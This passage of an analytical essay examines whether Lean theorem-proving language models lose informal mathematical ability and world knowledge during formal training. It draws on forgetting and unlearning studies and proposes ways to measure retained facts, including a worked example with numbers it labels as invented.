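Ren and colleagues treat the comparison as a sign that the gap between informal and formal mathematics is narrowing, not as a measure of retention. It gives some support for that, but a difference of two problems out of 15 is small, and the prover's extra attempts and access to the answers make the gap look narrower than it would in a matched test.

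### Leaving informal proofs to another model

Some systems get their informal mathematics from a separate model rather than from the prover. Seed-Prover 1.5 divides the work among three models. A natural-language model, which started from ByteDance's general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes an informal proof. A second model turns this into a Lean outline of smaller lemmas without proofs. The Lean prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the second model revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system sends the lemma back to the natural-language model, which breaks it down further.

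The full system proved 580 of 660 problems in its version of PutnamBench, compared with 359 for the Lean prover alone. But it also used far more computation per problem, so the difference doesn't measure what the informal proofs contributed.

Hilbert, another recent system, divides the work similarly. Chen and colleagues say that a strong general reasoning model does the informal mathematics and a specialized model writes the Lean code. They list its PutnamBench score as 70.0%, with an average of 1,840 attempts per problem.

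Chen and colleagues use a general model for informal mathematics because such models have become very good at it. They note that DeepSeekMath-V2, which works in natural language, scored almost perfectly on the 2024 Putnam competition, whereas AlphaProof proved 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. A developer with access to both kinds of model would use the stronger one for each job even if the Lean prover had forgotten nothing, so these designs don't show that specialized provers have become bad at informal mathematics. The natural-language model was also more efficient at checking whether proposed lemmas were false, so Chen and colleagues used it for that while training the model that writes the outlines.

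A more informative experiment would have the Lean prover write the informal proofs in such a system, then give that job to the general model it was trained from, keeping everything else the same. If the system proved fewer theorems with the prover's informal proofs, that would suggest the prover had lost informal skill that matters in practice. Nobody would need to grade the informal proofs by hand, since Lean would check the final result.

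### Mathematical training in other models

Evidence from models that aren't Lean provers suggests what such tests might find. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other areas. They also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematical data alone, using different methods. The models trained with reinforcement learning also did well on other kinds of task, while those trained with SFT often lost general abilities.

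This agrees with the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But Lean provers usually go through SFT before reinforcement learning, so the better results of reinforcement learning don't show that a prover's ability to converse or follow instructions survived the SFT.

Informal mathematics is probably more likely to survive formal training than either of these in a prover that reasons before it writes, because the prover practices it on nearly every training problem. In tests by Chung and colleagues, the fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-V2 scored zero on conversations with several requests, which fits this expectation. But those conversations also required tool calls, so a prover that could still hold an ordinary conversation might have failed them too.

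## Knowledge of the world in a prover's weights

Nobody seems to have published an MMLU or TriviaQA score for a prover whose training after the base model dealt only with Lean. The model card *Goedel Prover V2 8B* gives results on miniF2F and PutnamBench. Li and colleagues used miniF2F and ProofNet to check their prover for catastrophic forgetting. Evidence on whether a prover still knows facts such as the capital of Peru has to come from a test of mathematical knowledge, a science test of one unusual prover, and experiments on models that never trained on Lean.

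### Two tests that come close

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, gave several provers multiple-choice questions about university mathematics. Each question describes a problem and asks which theorem or idea would help most in solving it. For a problem about how long a random walk takes to reach either of two boundaries, the right choice is the optional stopping theorem, and the four wrong ones are other results from probability theory. The researchers also asked for direct answers to problems in ordinary mathematical language, with no Lean proof.

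| Model | Multiple choice | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | 53.1% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after SFT | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, first version, after SFT | 21.2% | 4.9% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 58.0% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the first Goedel-Prover both start from the model in the first row, so the table contains a real before-and-after comparison. To interpret it, it helps to subtract what a model would earn by guessing:

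retained share = (prover's score − chance) / (base model's score − chance).

If every question has five options, like the one about the random walk, random guessing would score 20% on average. On that assumption, DeepSeek's prover kept 38% of its base model's advantage over guessing after SFT, and the first Goedel-Prover kept 4%.

These drops are large, but lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of them. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model almost a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, scored slightly lower. Its weights can hardly hold less mathematical knowledge, so the scores must depend partly on something else, perhaps on whether a model gives its choice in the expected form. Yuan and colleagues also found that adding a tree search to the reinforcement-learned DeepSeek prover raised its score on the multiple-choice questions from 33.9% to 38.7%, with no change to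 its weights or the knowledge in them.

The direct answers suggest the same thing for DeepSeek's prover, which got better at them as its multiple-choice score fell. The first Goedel-Prover did badly on both direct answers and multiple choice. It also proved fewer theorems in Lean when Yuan and colleagues added an English hint, based on the correct multiple-choice answer, about which theorem to use. The same kind of hint helped DeepSeek-R1. Goedel-Prover therefore has trouble with the English text, whether or not it knows the theorem.

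InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, which its developers trained for mathematics more broadly, got 64% of the multiple-choice questions right and proved 13.1% of the benchmark's problems in Lean, compared with 10.6% for the first Goedel-Prover. So a model of this size can write Lean about as well as an early specialized prover and still do well on questions in English.

The closest thing to a test of knowledge outside mathematics comes from the food-delivery company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover that scored 79.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Meituan's general reasoning model scored 80.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the prover kept 98% of the general model's margin above that. It also scored about 2 points lower than the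 general model on the 2025 AIME and 1 point lower on a programming test. The researchers concluded that formal training had slightly weakened its informal reasoning.

The prover's training data included some of the general model's training examples, to preserve its informal reasoning. The GPQA result therefore shows only that a strong prover can keep its science score with this kind of help. GPQA also rewards reasoning, so a model could forget some isolated facts without losing many points. MMLU would be a broader test and easy to set up, since the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 89.7% for an earlier general model in the same family.

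### Factual scores after other fine-tuning

Experiments on other models give indirect evidence about how narrow fine-tuning affects a model's factual knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on five writing tasks, one after another: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate and writing headlines. None of these tasks teaches or contradicts the facts in MMLU.

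The researchers ran MMLU before and after the whole sequence. They also tested reading comprehension with RACE, a set of English exams in which each question comes with a passage and four possible answers.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | RACE before | RACE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3% | 24.1% | 41.4% | 27.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3% | 29.9% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

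Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. LLaMA's MMLU score fell to that level, and BLOOMZ kept only about 8% of its small advantage over guessing. Luo and colleagues report a smaller drop for BLOOMZ, 18%, because they averaged over all five stages and compared raw scores without subtracting chance.

The RACE scores are a reason to doubt that the facts disappeared. A RACE passage contains the information needed to answer, so a model can fail without having forgotten any facts about the world. LLaMA's advantage over guessing on RACE still shrank by five-sixths. Whatever caused that, such as trouble following the question or choosing an option, would lower the MMLU score too. The researchers didn't try to bring the scores back, so the experiment can't show how much of the MMLU drop, if any, came from lost facts.

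*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) proposes measuring the two kinds of loss separately, using two probabilities for each fact: that of the answer after the bare question, and that of the answer in the requested form after an instruction. For example, a tester could measure how likely the model is to continue "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima", and how likely it is to reply "B" when told to choose among four lettered cities. If only the second probability falls, the model still knows the fact.

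Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, kept 34% of its MMLU advantage, while LLaMA kept none. Goedel-Prover-V2 also started from models with broad instruction training, so its factual knowledge may have stayed easier to access than that of a prover built from a raw model. However, this inference rests on one pair of old, weak models. Luo and colleagues also found more forgetting in larger models, but their smallest BLOOMZ started at 27.2% on MMLU and had almost nothing to lose.

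### Facts that returned after unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, while leaving the rest alone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether it removes the knowledge or only hides it.

Under a strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the weights afterwards have zero mutual information with it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. After unlearning, the weights should give no clue about which of the two dates the model had learned.

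Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when one event happened shouldn't help a model date an unrelated one, so an improvement on the 157 suggests the model still had those facts.

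The experiments tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8B version of Llama 3. Gradient difference trains the model to give the facts a low probability while continuing to train it on other text. RMU scrambles some of the model's internal activations when it processes text about the chosen subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This result is for unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

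Deeb and Roger also tried much stronger unlearning. In one RMU run on the historical dates, accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back most of the dates. This matters for provers because it shows that a badly damaged model can appear to lack facts that are still in its weights.

Unlearned facts didn't always return. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then applied unlearning to those facts. The recovery rate was below 35% for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

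A later study, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), compared six unlearning methods and found that emphasizing the relevant keywords in a prompt often brought the knowledge back. Emphasis stopped working when a method disrupted the model's handling of the whole prompt, but the model then also lost much of its general ability. This complicates the argument about provers, because training can do broad damage as well as hide knowledge.

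### From unlearning to Lean training

The case for thinking that provers keep their facts is an inference:

1. Lean training doesn't target facts about the world.
2. Facts that training doesn't target tend to stay in the weights.
3. So most of these facts are probably still in a prover's weights.

Training can make a fact hard for a model to recall without ever mentioning it. The writing tasks that Luo and colleagues used didn't target MMLU, but LLaMA's score on it still fell to about chance. Lean training doesn't target facts about the world either. Unlike the unlearning method gradient difference, it doesn't penalize a model for getting a date right, but this gives those facts less protection than it seems to.

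The unlearning results support the claim that untargeted facts stay, because even the facts that unlearning targeted mostly stayed. However, unlearning usually includes a second objective that preserves the model's other abilities and so keeps the model fairly close to where it started, and Lean training often has no such objective. The RMU run that severely lowered the model's other scores makes this difference less worrying, but it covered only one method and one set of facts.

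The facts that returned were also mostly well-known ones, such as the dates of major events. A base model's training data probably mentions the founding of the World Health Organization thousands of times, and a village schoolteacher once or twice. The invented birth years show that the way a model learned a fact can affect whether it survives. If the model learned rare facts as weakly as it learned those birth years, Lean training may well have erased them.

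The biggest doubt concerns how long the training lasts. Luo and colleagues used 100,000 examples, at most 512 tokens each, and trained on them three times. If that number applies to each of the five tasks, the whole sequence used at most

5 × 100,000 × 512 × 3 = 768 million tokens.

The first Goedel-Prover, with roughly 0.3 billion tokens of proofs, is in the same range, though its learning rate was two and a half to five times as high. One pass over Goedel-Prover-V2's SFT data is an estimated 14.4 billion tokens, 19 times as much. The unlearning experiments covered fewer than 800 facts at a time. No experiment on recovering facts is nearly as long as a modern prover's training.

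More training needn't cause proportionally more damage, because once a model predicts Lean proofs well, each further example changes the weights only slightly. But new rounds bring harder problems and longer reasoning, so the changes don't stop. Goedel-Prover-V2 regained much of its tool use, which is encouraging, but facts about the world may be harder to recover, because each needs its own trace in the weights, whereas a model can practise calling tools on any subject.

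A prover made from a large general model probably still has most of the common facts that its base model learned. The argument doesn't justify confidence about rare facts or a percentage estimate for either kind.

### Four ways to measure what remains

A tester can avoid the problem of provers answering in Lean by using a likelihood test, which doesn't require the prover to write anything. The tester gives the model a question with lettered options, reads off the probability it assigns to each letter, and counts the most probable letter as its choice. Suppose a prover assigns 99.8% probability to starting a Lean proof and splits the rest among A, B, C and D as 0.04%, 0.10%, 0.03% and 0.03%. The test records B, even though the prover would almost never answer with a letter in conversation.

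Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can still underestimate what the prover knows, because Lean training may have left it with a bias toward one letter. Asking every question four times with the options in rotated order exposes this bias, since a model that always picks A then scores exactly 25%. Comparing the probabilities of the options' full text creates another bias, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. A good score can also overstate what the prover knows, since it may rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one.

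In few-shot prompting, the tester puts several answered questions before the new one and reads what the model writes next. The examples show the model what the task is without changing its weights. A correct answer to an open question, such as one from TriviaQA, is good evidence that the prover has the fact, provided the examples don't give it away, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the prover lacks it. Luo and colleagues put five examples before each MMLU question, and LLaMA's accuracy still fell to chance. A prover may also have become worse at learning from examples in English, so a tester should try several prompts and give the base model the same ones.

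In brief fine-tuning on separate facts, the tester trains the prover on some questions and scores it on unrelated ones, as in the unlearning experiments. Deeb and Roger checked this method by teaching a model invented birth years, training only the first half of its layers until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to hide some of those years. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining the model on some of the hidden years raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

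Recovery therefore works even when a model hides particular facts and still gives similar ones, but it may not work every time. If a model blocked each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts wouldn't unblock the others, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the others were gone. The method also involves trying several learning rates (Deeb and Roger tried six) and keeping the best score, so that score is partly luck.

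A linear probe tests the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The tester feeds the prover true and false statements, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Quito is the capital of Peru", and records the activations from one layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the total is high enough. The probe's accuracy on new statements indicates whether the activations contain information about which statements are true.

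A probe learns from labelled statements, so it may learn something other than truth. With 4,000 activations and only 500 statements, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new statements counts. That accuracy may still come from surface clues if the false statements contain odder combinations of words. Repeating the probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the accuracy such clues can explain.

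Probes can also miss a fact that is in the weights, because it may not appear in the activations for a particular sentence. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models after unlearning with RMU, yet other researchers have extracted the information from such models with carefully written prompts. A failed probe on a prover would therefore be weak evidence that a fact had been erased.

### A worked example with invented numbers

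Suppose a tester gives a base model and a prover the same multiple-choice questions with four options each. All the scores in this example are invented. The base model gets 80% right and the prover 30%, so the retained share is

(30 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 5/55, or about 9%.

That looks like severe forgetting, but with 300 questions, the margin of error on the prover's score is about 5 points either way, so the retained share could be from zero to 19%. With 3,000 questions, the range narrows to between 6% and 12%.

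The tester then fine-tunes the prover briefly on other facts, and its score on the original questions rises to 75%. The retained share is now

(75 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 50/55, or about 91%.

The rise from 30% to 75% is not enough to establish that Lean training had only suppressed the facts, because the fine-tuning might have taught the prover something that helps with the test, such as a clue to one of the answers or a flaw in the way someone wrote the wrong options. For example, if the right year is usually the middle one, a model can learn that pattern from any set of dates.

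The tester trains a control model, which starts from random weights, on the same facts. It scores 27%. The control could pick up the same clues and flaws, but it had no earlier knowledge to recover, so the difference between 75% and 27% must come from something the prover had before the fine-tuning. If the control had reached 70%, the prover's 91% would be almost no evidence that it had kept the facts.

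A control with random weights is still rather weak because it can't read English. It would miss any sentence in the training set that gives away a test answer to a competent reader. A model that reads well but has learned little about the world would be better, and NanoProof's pretrained network comes fairly close. Another option is to test the prover on facts it can't have learned. Deeb and Roger did something similar with invented birth years that a model had never seen. After training on some of them, the model got at most 31.2% of the others right.

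The base model should go through the same fine-tuning as the prover, since practice may help it too. If its score rises from 80% to 84%, the prover's retained share is (75 − 25)/(84 − 25), or 85%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate also uses the fine-tuned base model's score but doesn't subtract the 25% expected by chance, so it would be 75/84, or 89%.

If the prover had instead reached only 40%, the tester couldn't conclude that the other facts were gone, because the fine-tuning might have failed to bring them out. To make a case for erasure, the tester would have to teach the missing facts to both the prover and a control that reads equally well, and find that the prover learned them no faster than the control.
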